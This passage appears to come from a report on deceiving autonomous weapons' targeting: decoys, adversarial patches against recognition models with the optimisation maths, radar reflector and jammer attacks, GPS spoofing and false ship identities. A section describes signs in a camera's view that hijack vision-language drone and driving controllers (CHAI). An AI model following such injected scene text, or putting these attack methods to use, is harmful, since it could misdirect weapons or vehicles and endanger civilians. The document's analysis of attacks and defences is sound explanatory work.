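The main defence against decoys and camouflage is to fit the weapon with several kinds of sensor. A mannequin has a soldier's outline but no body heat, and paint changes how a truck looks far more than it changes the heat from its engine. According to Vesti.bg, the Ukrainian publication Defence Express said that a drone operator using a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes on the zebra trucks.

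If two sensors each err 5% of the time, independently of each other, both err in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. As with the backup sensors discussed earlier, the benefit of a second sensor depends on whether the weapon requires one match or two. The table assumes that each sensor misses 5% of targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of other objects.

| The weapon attacks if | False alarms | Misses | To hide a target, the enemy must defeat | To pass off a decoy, the enemy must fool |
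|---|---|---|---|---|
| both sensors report a match | 0.25% | 9.75% | either sensor | both sensors |
| at least one reports a match | 9.75% | 0.25% | both sensors | either sensor |

A weapon that requires both a thermal match and a camera match is harder to trick with a mannequin, but zebra stripes that defeat its camera will hide a truck from it. Designers can reduce this trade-off by combining the two scores instead of using a simple vote, so that a very strong thermal match makes up for a weak camera match. They still have to decide what the weapon does when its sensors disagree. Near civilians, the sensible choice is to require both matches and accept more missed targets.

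Bad weather can undo the independence behind the figure of 0.25%. Suppose each sensor errs 1% of the time in clear air and 41% of the time in dense fog, with fog one day in ten. Its average error rate is still 5%. Even if the sensors err independently of each other within each kind of weather, they err together in

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7%

of cases, almost seven times as often as the simple calculation suggests. Nearly all these joint errors happen in fog, when they err together about 17% of the time. Fog weakens thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones, so a radar makes a better partner for a camera in such weather.

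A decoy built to fool both the camera and the thermal sensor degrades targeting more than fog does. If it fools the camera nine times in ten and the thermal sensor eight times in ten, it fools both 72% of the time, whatever their error rates on ordinary objects. The Serbian dummies with warm water were an early attempt to do this. According to El Español, Chinese makers now claim that some of their replicas copy both heat and radio signatures, and they also sell fake hangars that give off heat. These are advertising claims without published tests.

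Adding a sensor still helps because the enemy has to copy one more property, which makes each decoy more expensive. The War Zone reports that General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer deceive advanced algorithms. He wanted decoys that imitate a real aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", such as the traffic around a plane that flies regularly. Analysts with weeks of satellite images can notice that a plane never moves, but a missile seeker with only a few seconds of images can't unless someone has given it that information before launch.

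Several correct signs can still lead to the wrong conclusion if they share a weakness, such as being out of date. On 12 May 1999, Haun saw a long metal barn near the village of Viti. Intelligence had placed Serbian tanks in the village, and muddy tracks led to the barn from earth banks like those the Serbs dug for tanks. He bombed the barn and believed for 11 years that he had destroyed armour. When he visited in 2010, the family who owned it confirmed that tanks had made the tracks. But the Serbs had left the day before the attack, and the family had moved their tractor, car and 60 sheep into it.

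## Patterns computed to fool recognition models

An enemy who has a copy of the recognition model, or can build a similar one, can compute a pattern that makes the model err. The pattern doesn't have to resemble a target. In 2018, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with markings that made an image recognition program classify it as a rifle, although people still saw a turtle. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example, and they call a printed pattern that covers only part of a scene an adversarial patch.

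Opinions differ on how much these attacks matter in war. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas that attacks on AI affect most immediately. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the American research organisation RAND, found that many attacks designed to hide objects are infeasible in operations because they require too much knowledge and rely on impractical means.

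### What the attacker computes

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, a model *f* and a loss function *L*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that

maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δ_i*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

The limit *ε* keeps the change small enough to escape notice. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fudan University, applies this usual definition to radar images. For a patch, the limit is on area, so the attacker may choose any colours, but only inside the patch.

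An attacker who has the model can work out how to alter an image to fool it with little guesswork. During training, engineers calculate how the loss, a measure of the model's error, changes with each of the model's internal numbers. The same method shows how the loss changes with each pixel.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Take a very simple model that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "tank". Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens every other pixel by the same amount, the score falls by

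10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

If the model originally gave "tank" a probability of 90% and the scores for other labels stay the same, the probability drops to about 31%. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, typically moving the score by only 0.03 and leaving the probability at about 90%. The computed change moves the score 100 times as far, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A model can therefore do well in tests with noisy images and still fail on a computed pattern. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but many respond to small changes in roughly the same way.

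Models also rely on features that people would ignore. The Fudan researchers mapped which parts of a radar image most influenced a classifier trained on the MSTAR collection, and found that it relied more on the ground than on the vehicle. Earlier studies of such classifiers had similar results. An attacker can mislead such a model by changing the ground.

### From altered pixels to printed patterns

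An attacker can rarely change the pixels inside a weapon's camera, and anyone with that much access to an enemy's computers could do worse damage in other ways. A pattern used in the field has to be a physical object, and the attacker doesn't control the angle, distance or light when the camera records it.

Designers therefore compute the average loss over many simulated views. Let *t* stand for a random combination of rotation, size and brightness, and *A*(*δ*, *x*, *t*) for the image *x* with the patch pasted in under those conditions. The designers choose the patch that

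maximises the average of *L*(*f*(*A*(*δ*, *x*, *t*)), *y*) over many images *x* and conditions *t*

The result is a compromise between views. If overhead and side views are equally common, a patch that succeeds 60% of the time from each is better than one that succeeds 95% of the time from overhead and 5% from the side, which averages 50%. Designers usually also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which printing and photography tend to blur.

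Distance is a particular problem for patches because, as the camera moves away, each pixel covers a larger part of the patch and averages the colours there, turning fine black and white stripes grey. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tried to reduce this loss by building patches from larger areas of uniform colour. They showed the patches on screens beside life-sized cardboard figures and report that their design hid people from an older model for detecting people better than previous designs.

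Larger blocks of colour help only up to a point. The camera in an earlier example shows a standing person 18 pixels tall at 500 metres, so each pixel covers about 10 centimetres at that distance. A poster 1.2 metres wide spans 120 pixels at 50 metres, 12 at 500 metres and 3 at 2 kilometres. The poster would have to be 48 metres wide to span 120 pixels at 2 kilometres.

The best-known early trials in the physical world used road signs. Researchers made a classifier mistake stop signs for other signs by putting black and white stickers on them in computed positions. In 2020 the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85. The tape lengthened the middle stroke of the 3, which made it look a little like an 8 to people too. This method is closer to ordinary camouflage than to a computed pattern, and it required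 no knowledge of the camera's software.

### Hiding a target and imitating one

A pattern hides a target by lowering the detector's score below the confidence threshold. Passing one thing off as another requires raising one label's score above all the others, as the turtle's markings did for "rifle".

A pattern can hide a target without touching it. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, showed that a patch elsewhere in the scene could suppress nearly all detections by YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. Such a patch can protect targets, but it can also endanger civilians. If a weapon finds a launcher by radar and breaks off the attack only when its camera detects people nearby, a patch that suppresses those detections would let the attack continue.

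Imitation could do more direct harm than hiding. If an enemy put a pattern on a bus that made a weapon classify the bus as a rocket launcher, the weapon might attack it, and people looking at the bus would have no idea why. Most recent experiments on aerial and radar images test hiding, so there is much less evidence on how well imitation would work from the air.

### How much the attacker needs to know

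Researchers distinguish "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker has the complete model, from "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker has no access to its inner workings. RAND's Zhang and colleagues tested several levels of knowledge in between. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten categories, and attacked it digitally. An attacker without the model trained a substitute, computed image changes to fool it, and relied on those changes to fool the original too.

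| What the attacker has | Share of images the model classifies correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the network's design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The complete model | 8% |

Random guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time. Keeping everything secret therefore saved only ten of the 65 percentage points of accuracy that the strongest attack took away. When the attacker's training images were blurred, as might happen if the two sides used different cameras, the model still got only 20% right.

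These attacks could alter every pixel, though, and the network was small. Patches against object detectors often transfer less well. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that patches computed against one version of the YOLO detector do not work well on the next. Secrecy may therefore protect a weapon's detector better than the table suggests, as long as the model stays secret. Du and colleagues mention reverse engineering as one way an attacker could learn everything about a detector, and an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition may find the model in the weapon's memory.

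### Printed patches under aerial cameras

Du and colleagues also ran one of the first trials in which an aerial camera filmed printed patches. They knew everything about the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained to find cars in overhead images. They fixed posters measuring 119 by 84 centimetres to the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. For each car, they divided the detector's average score with the poster by its average score without it.

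In the street below the building, the posters reduced the scores to between 20% and 34% of normal. In the car park under the drone, scores fell to 21% of normal for a blue car, 51% for a grey one and 75% for a white one. Long printed strips on the ground around a car were less effective, reducing scores to 43% and 75%.

A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, reducing the score to 20% of its normal value leaves 0.18, and the detector misses the car. Reducing it to 75% leaves about 0.68, so the detector still reports the car.

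Part of the effect also came from covering the roof at all. When the researchers digitally pasted patches into images of the car park, the computed patterns lowered scores by 88% on average, but random colours lowered them by 51%. The printed posters in the car park lowered the grey car's score by 49% and the white car's by 25%, no more than random colours did digitally. The computed patterns look more important in the street, where random colours lowered scores by only 29% digitally and the printed roof posters lowered them by at least 66%. The researchers reported no results for printed posters with random colours, so we can't tell from this trial how much the computation added.

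In June 2026, Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* re-examined how well such patches work once printed, but only its digital results are new. All eleven of its values for printed patches, and its total numbers of video frames, match those of Du and colleagues, whom the caption of its results table cites. The two papers therefore provide evidence from a single physical trial, which used three cars.

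The digital results show how much random colours can affect the detector. The table gives the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when it misses cars or raises false alarms.

| Pattern | On the roof | On the ground around the car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56 |
| Random colours | 20 | 27 |
| Computed | 6 | 7 |

Random colours on the roof account for 36 of the 50 points lost to the computed pattern. An enemy who knew nothing about the detector could apparently get most of the effect with a randomly coloured sheet.

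Both papers conclude that simulating rain, snow and fog while designing a patch doesn't make it more effective. In Woo and Lee's results, whether it helps depends on the measure. Patches designed with simulated weather lowered the detector's scores for cars less than patches designed without it, but they lowered its average precision more in all six comparisons. Average precision is arguably the better guide to whether a weapon would find the car.

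In digital tests, the ground pattern lowered scores by 86% and the roof pattern by 73%, but the roof pattern worked better in print. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint alter how a car lines up with the pattern around it, while a poster on the roof moves with the car. They list testing only one detector, YOLOv3, as a limitation. It dates from 2018, and newer detectors may react differently.

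### Radar and infrared

Printed colours make no difference to synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An attacker has to change the echoes, either with reflectors or with a transmitter.

RAND researchers simulated the cheap metal reflectors that small boats carry. Adding one at the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images lowered a detector's average precision from 57 to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its average precision to 56. They also point out that an analyst can tell from a bright spot on a radar image that somebody has put something there.

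Earlier designs for reflector attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, instead looked for reflector arrangements that work over a range of angles. In simulation, with four reflectors and full knowledge of the model, they fooled a vehicle classifier 69.1% of the time. They write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) system.

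The Fudan group has published two further attacks that exist only on computers. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, describes a pattern that weakens part of a ship's echo. It cut a ship detector's average precision from 97.9 to 37.2, although the paper's text gives the starting value as 96.7. The share of ships the detector missed rose from 4% to 41%. False alarms also rose, from one in about 23 images to one in every image, so an attack meant to hide ships could also send a weapon after something that isn't there.

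This attack would require a jammer whose signal combines with the real echoes in just the right way. The researchers also set the size and position of each pattern using the ship's known location. RAND had already raised a more basic objection, that a transmitter able to put false information into a radar image could also hide an object from human analysts, so an enemy has little reason to settle for a signal that fools only the software.

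*SRAW-Attack* bends the radar image slightly, the background more than the vehicle, without adding anything to it. Averaged over eight classifiers, this changed the answer for 78.6% of the images each had got right. The classifiers had labelled between 96% and 99.7% of the unaltered test images correctly, so high accuracy in an ordinary test did not protect them. Zhang and colleagues at Fudan concede that bending a radar image by physical means would be difficult.

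To fool a thermal camera, an attacker has to change how warm a surface looks. Bagley and colleagues mention that research on physical attacks has spread to infrared. In 2021, a group at Tsinghua University got a thermal detector to miss some pedestrians by giving them boards with small light bulbs. Hiding a truck this way would be harder, since its engine and exhaust give off far more heat than a person does.

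### Written words as an attack

Some recognition models learn from pictures paired with text, and a written word in the scene can affect how they classify an object. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and their CLIP model classified the apple as an iPod.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can be vulnerable to a more serious version of this. Engineers have begun to use them to steer drones and cars. The operator gives the model a written task, the model uses the task and the camera image to generate a text description of the next action, and a conventional controller carries it out. The model converts the operator's text and the image into the same kind of numbers and processes them together, so it can treat a command on a sign as part of its instructions.

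In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with signs in the camera's view. In simulation, their highest success rates were 95.5% against a program that finds objects in drone video from a written description, 81.8% against a driving program and 72.8% against a drone choosing an emergency landing site. Against a real robotic vehicle, the highest rate was at least 87%.

Whether a sign fooled the driving program depended on its appearance as well as its wording. When the researchers showed the program a sign that read "Proceed", it correctly stopped for pedestrians crossing the street, but after they changed the sign's colours slightly, the program drove on. They therefore had a computer search for wording and appearance together, over many images of a scene, so that one sign would also work on images not used in the search. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish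 and English worked too.

The attacker in these tests couldn't look inside the model, but could try out signs on it beforehand and knew the operator's written instructions. An enemy would find it harder to try out signs on a military system, or to learn its instructions, than to do the same with a commercial one.

These were research systems, not weapons, and the results don't apply to every kind of recognition software. A classifier that learned only the labels "tank", "truck" and "nothing" can't follow a written command. The letters must also be large enough for the camera to resolve. If a letter has to be 10 pixels high, the camera in the earlier example can read it from 500 metres only if it is at least a metre tall. A person watching the drone's video would understand the trick at once, but an autonomous weapon may operate without anyone monitoring its video.

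### Whether such attacks would work in war

RAND's doubts rest partly on a field trial. The researchers drove a Jeep through woodland and high desert with printed patches on the vehicle and along its route, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. The patches had reduced detection almost to zero in computer tests, but in the field they worked only at low heights. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work against distant surveillance aircraft, and a patch that size could protect only something that stays in one place.

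They add that hiding a moving vehicle from a video camera is hard even with a very good patch. If the patch works in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector will still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. The average is correct, but neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the detections will probably come in clusters, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time.

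RAND also argues that simpler measures often do better, and tested this on software that recognises speakers from intercepted audio. The software identified 82% of speakers correctly in unaltered recordings. A computed disturbance lowered this to 70%, added static lowered it to 56%, and a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners couldn't notice, lowered it to 32%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the computed disturbance was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. The images of cars with random colours on their roofs are better evidence for RAND's point. There the random colours had most of the effect of the computed pattern, without the effort of computing one.

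Du and colleagues' posters lowered scores at 40 and 60 metres, with different cameras and detectors, so the height limit of 30 metres is not a general rule. The effect depends on how many pixels the poster fills, and a lens that enlarges a distant vehicle also enlarges the poster on its roof. But a detector may recognise a car only 30 pixels long, and a 1.2-metre poster on it would then span about eight pixels, too few for a detailed pattern.

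RAND imagined surveillance from far away, using cameras, radar and intercepted signals, with people reviewing each detection. A small attack drone may have one camera and no reviewer, and it comes within a few tens of metres of its target, so patches have a better chance against it. Even so, the drone may have found the vehicle from farther off, where the patch was a blur, and the patch would then have to make the drone lose a target it was already following.

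The results published since 2022 weaken RAND's objection less than their success rates suggest, because the radar attacks remain simulations and the 2026 study of aerial patches contains no new physical trial. *CHAI* is the main exception, because its signs worked on a real vehicle and their designers had no access to the model's inner workings. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which relies on existing literature rather than new measurements, still warns that such academic attacks may fail in real situations and that ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical for anyone who has access.

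RAND's study is also limited to hiding. The researchers left false targets for later work, so their conclusion is no reassurance about a pattern that makes a civilian vehicle look like a military one.

### Defences and their price

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model while they train it. For each training image, the program first computes the change *δ* that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the model's internal numbers *θ* to lower the loss on the altered image. In short, the engineers choose the *θ* that

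minimises the average over all images of [ the maximum over *δ* of *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

The Fudan group tested this defence and two others on one of its radar classifiers. The other two were randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the image, and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

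| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes, step-by-step method (PGD) | 79% | 48% | 77% | 46% |
| Pixel changes, Carlini-Wagner method | 69% | 49% | 65% | 43% |
| Bending the image (SRAW) | 82% | 63% | 80% | 79% |

Adversarial training was the only defence that helped much against all three types of attack, and about half or more of the attacks still succeeded. It helped most against the step-by-step attack, which the engineers had used in the training. Compression removes small pixel changes but hardly affects an image whose shapes have moved. Bagley and colleagues judge that adversarial training is somewhat effective but attackers have found it easy to get around.

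The table doesn't show how the defence affects accuracy on unaltered images, because the paper doesn't report the defended classifier's results on them. RAND did measure this effect for a different defence, which shuffles an image's pixels in a secret order before the model processes it. The shuffling made attacks much less effective, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 20%.

A defence like this costs accuracy all the time and pays off only under attack. Without it, RAND's small network classified 73% of ordinary images correctly and 18% of images that an attacker with no inside knowledge had altered. If shuffling leaves 58% accuracy and stops every attack, it is worth having only if an attacker has altered more than about 27% of the images:

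(73 − 58) / (73 − 18) = 0.27

If RAND's 20% means percentage points, accuracy drops to 53% and the break-even share is 36%. Both figures make the defence look better than it would be in practice, because no real defence stops every attack.

RAND also tried splitting the training data among three models, so that the armed forces could replace a model if an enemy stole its details. Each model was weaker because it had less data. When attacked without inside knowledge, the three models identified only 10% to 12% of images correctly, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. RAND considers this defence worthwhile only if an enemy is likely to steal the model.

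Two of RAND's other suggestions avoid this kind of loss but require extra computing time or equipment. A weapon can run its detector on the same image at several sizes, since a patch that works at one size often fails at another. RAND did not measure how well this works, and it would be less reliable against patches that keep their structure as they shrink, like those of Bagley and colleagues. As with ordinary decoys, a weapon can also check the camera against a different kind of sensor, because a poster that fools a camera has no effect on radar.

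Retraining against one known trick can take little effort, as the radar detector that recovered from 32 to 56 shows. RAND estimates that updating software can take hours and training personnel can take weeks. It is much harder to predict how long it will take to notice the trick, which the researchers write depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks. A false alarm leaves a wrecked decoy or a damaged bus for someone to find, but when a weapon flies over a hidden tank and reports nothing, its log looks the same as if the tank had never been there.

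## False navigation, radar and identification signals

False radio signals mislead a weapon about where it is, what is on the radar, or which ship or aircraft is nearby, whereas computed patterns mislead the software that recognises objects. A weapon can recognise a fuel tank correctly and still destroy the wrong one because its navigation system gives the wrong position.

### How a receiver finds its position

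Navigation satellites broadcast the time and their own orbits. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light, *c*, to get the distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, by an amount *b*, so every measured distance contains the same error:

measured distance to satellite *i* = true distance to satellite *i* + *cb*

A GPS receiver has to work out its latitude, longitude, height and clock error, *b*. Four unknowns need four equations, so a receiver typically needs a line of sight to four satellites, as Hunt (2026) explains in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. If the timing of one signal is wrong by a millionth of a second, the calculated distance to that satellite is wrong by 300 metres.

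A transmitter on the ground can imitate GPS signals because they are weak and have a predictable structure, according to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025). The real signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres. A transmitter 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer, so it can match their strength with about a millionth of the power. Once a receiver follows the imitation, the sender controls the signal delays and therefore the position the receiver calculates.

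To move the receiver's position, the sender has to change the signals' delays relative to each other. Delaying all the signals equally would not work, because the receiver would treat the extra delay as an error in its own clock, *b*. For the same reason, a single transmitter gives every receiver in range the same false position. Receivers on ships 5 and 30 kilometres away measure the same differences between the false signals, and each counts the extra travel time as part of *b*. Newsbeast's *Σκιώδης πόλεμος GPS στον Κόλπο* reports that large numbers of ships do appear stacked on one spot on public maps of the Strait of Hormuz.

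Jamming drowns out the signals with noise. The receiver then reports no position, and the software can switch to another navigation aid or break off the attack. A spoofed receiver instead reports a false position that looks normal. Jamming can still be dangerous without a false position if it cuts a weapon off from its operators. In June 2026 Ukraine said that it had lost control of a naval drone after Russian electronic interference, and that the drone had drifted towards the Romanian coast (Popescu (2026), in *Constanța drone explosion*).

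### A one-kilometre box and an 800-metre error

Suppose a commander allows a weapon to attack trucks inside a square one kilometre wide, where there are no civilians. False signals make its receiver report a position 800 metres west of the true one. When the software calculates that the weapon is inside the square, the weapon is really inside another square 800 metres to the east. The two squares share a strip only 200 metres wide, so 80% of the ground the weapon searches lies outside the permitted area. For an error *e* along one side of a box of width *L*, with *e* no larger than *L*,

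share of the search outside the box = *e* / *L*

The weapon finds a truck and recognises it correctly. To calculate the truck's position, the software adds the truck's measured distance and direction to the weapon's own false position, so the result is wrong too. The weapon calculates that the truck is inside the box and attacks it. The log records the weapon as never having left the box.

A list of protected places fails in the same way. A weapon programmed to avoid a hospital's coordinates will instead avoid a patch of ground 800 metres east of the hospital.

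Designers can keep the weapon a set distance inside the edge of its box to allow for ordinary navigation errors. Allowing for an 800-metre error in any direction would require an 800-metre margin on every side, which would leave nothing of a one-kilometre box. A ten-kilometre box would still have a usable square 8.4 kilometres on each side, or about 71% of its area. But the sender of false signals can choose an error larger than the margin.

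The harm from false navigation signals depends on what else the weapon checks. A munition that searches for warships will probably find nothing to attack if false signals bring it over a town. A drone that flies to stored coordinates and dives without checking for a target hits whatever is below it. If false signals add a constant error *e* to its measured position, a drone sent to *T* comes down at *T* − *e*.

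### Interference around the Gulf

The shipping intelligence firm Windward reported that interference had disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Hunt reports that the ships' systems showed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. On 7 March Windward counted more than 1,650 affected vessels (The Indian Express, *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz*). Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that interference was still affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November, and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

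The interference affected the ships incidentally. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Hunt that jamming and spoofing are an "easy, straightforward shield" against drones. Thomas Withington of the British think tank RUSI said that the United States and several Gulf states, like Iran, interfere with satellite navigation, mainly around airports, refineries and other likely targets. His colleague Noah Sylvia said that Israel uses spoofing to make Hezbollah's and Hamas's cheaper satellite-guided munitions less accurate. Successful spoofing makes these munitions miss, but the defender does not necessarily control where they land.

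An error of 800 metres is small compared with others that have been reported. An airline pilot told Hunt that cockpit maps had shown aircraft up to a mile (1.6 kilometres) from their real flight path, and Inside GNSS mentions daily errors of hundreds of kilometres near the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. Smaller errors are more dangerous for a weapon confined to a small area, because software can easily reject a fix that jumps to another country but may accept an 800-metre shift as a change of course.

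Most public evidence comes from ships and airliners, because they broadcast their positions, while armed forces rarely publish where their munitions landed. This evidence shows that false positions are common, but it does not measure how often they misdirect weapons.

### Drones that came down in the wrong country

In March 2026, Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian Baltic ports came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, without injuring anyone or reducing the plant's output (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). Others crashed in Finland. On 7 May, two drones flew into Latvia from Russia and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks. The defence minister resigned over the strike (Höller, *Ukrainian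 drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026), and the prime minister announced her resignation on 14 May (Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*). At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, with no reports of injuries (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

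Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones that hit the depot. Höller considers this the strongest public confirmation so far, but the drones were Ukrainian, and Ukraine had an obvious interest in blaming Russia. Russian transmitters are known to falsify satellite signals, so Russian interference probably pushed drones off course, but it is much less certain that Russia aimed them at NATO countries. The targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and Military Times notes that small navigation errors can grow over such distances. An Estonian colonel said that Russian air defence also played a part (Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*).

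The stray drones were a small part of the campaign. According to the Finnish armed forces, Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week of March. The Times, as relayed by UNIAN, reported that interference may have pushed about ten or more into NATO airspace since March. Ten out of 2,500 would be 0.4%, and the true share was lower because Ukraine also attacked in other weeks. This share excludes drones that lost their way and fell in Russia or the sea.

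In the Russian city of Rostov-on-Don, a drone hit the roof of an apartment building and injured 13 people, two of them seriously. Video shows it turning sharply to the right, descending, and flying about two more kilometres before the impact. The outlet Important Stories, cited by UNIAN, thought Russian electronic warfare had probably changed the drone's path. It based this on a video and expert opinion, not on the drone's navigation data.

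A similar crash in Romania shows why a sudden turn is weak evidence of spoofing. On 29 May 2026 a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați and injured two people (Los Angeles Times' *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building* (2026)). Romania's president said that Ukrainian air defence had probably hit it over the town of Reni and knocked it onto a new course (Topky's *Nové DETAILY o drone, ktorý zasiahol bytovku na území NATO*).

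These reports are relevant to autonomous weapons because a weapon that searches for targets uses the same kind of navigation to reach its search area and stay in it. None of the reports describes a drone that selected its own target.

### False echoes and false transmitters

A radar measures distance by timing its own pulse. The pulse travels out and back, so

distance = *c* × delay / 2

An enemy transmitter can record a radar pulse and send back a copy after a short delay. A delay of ten microseconds makes a false object appear on the radar 1.5 kilometres behind the transmitter, and if the delay changes steadily from pulse to pulse, the object seems to move. An air defence battery in automatic mode could classify it as a missile.

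The enemy transmitter can send its copy of a radar pulse only after the pulse arrives, so the false object normally appears farther away than the transmitter. To make it appear closer, the enemy would have to predict the next pulse, and radars vary their pulses to prevent this. A second radar at another site is a good check, because a copy timed to deceive the first radar will usually make the object appear in a different place on the second. The battery needs a working data link to compare the two radars' readings.

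Firing at a false object wastes a missile and can kill people. In Hawley's account, an accidental false track led a Patriot to hit an F/A-18 in 2003, and a deliberate false echo could have the same result.

A defender can deceive radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy with a simple transmitter that sends the same pulses as an air defence radar, because those pulses match the munitions' target profile. The defender can put the transmitter in an empty field to draw munitions away from the real radar. If the transmitter is beside a house, the munition comes down there. Using a camera to check for an antenna before the dive would help, but the defender could then add a dummy antenna.

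### False names

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. The position comes from the ship's satellite receiver, so a spoofed ship broadcasts a false position without any dishonesty by its crew. The crew types in some of the other information. In March 2026, at least eight ships near the Strait of Hormuz changed their destination field to messages such as "CHINA OWNER", hoping that Iranian forces would spare them, although most did not fly the Chinese flag. Nobody verifies this field in real time, according to Business Standard's *Why are ships in the Strait of Hormuz identifying themselves as Chinese?*

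Other false broadcasts fake a ship's whole identity. One tanker, carrying what was believed to be Iranian oil, used the name and registration number of the Jamal, a ship scrapped the year before (Tahir, *Zombie ship using fake ID to shuttle Iranian oil*, 2026). In November a supertanker called the Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking sites and seemed to pass the US naval blockade of Iran. It had no registration number or earlier voyages, and analysts think it may not exist (Bloomberg, *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic*, 2026).

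A weapon with a radar could expose the Khat Shekan, since there would be no echo at the broadcast position. Radar would not expose the false Jamal, because a real ship was there. Identifying it would require checking a register of scrapped ships, or comparing a camera image with a reliable picture of the original.

Aircraft broadcast their identity and position through a similar open system, ADS-B. An attacker can put a civilian broadcast on a drone to get past an air defence battery that spares everything with one, but if the battery ignores these broadcasts, airliners lose some of their protection. As with IFF, a missing signal is poor evidence of hostility. Windward said that interference had made some tankers "go dark", with no AIS signal.

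The table shows which signals a receiver can authenticate, meaning that it can check by cryptography who sent them.

| Signal | Can the receiver authenticate it? |
|---|---|
| Civilian GPS | No |
| Military satellite navigation | Yes, with the secret codes |
| Galileo, the EU's open service | The data since July 2025, but not yet the timing |
| Radar echo | No |
| Enemy radar transmission | No |
| AIS (ships) and ADS-B (aircraft) | No |
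| Encrypted military IFF | Yes, but it only identifies friends |

### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo attaches a cryptographic code to the data it broadcasts so that suitable receivers can check whether the data are authentic (European Commission, 2025). This free service makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it or protect against jamming, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*.

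A satellite navigation receiver uses both the data in a signal and the signal's arrival time, from which it calculates its distance from the satellite. An enemy who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it late can therefore pass the check on the data and still change the calculated position. A delay of 2.7 microseconds adds about 800 metres to one distance. The EU plans to add a service that protects the distance measurements and to authenticate civilian GPS data (EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*). Secret military codes make signals much harder to imitate, but rebroadcasting remains possible in principle.

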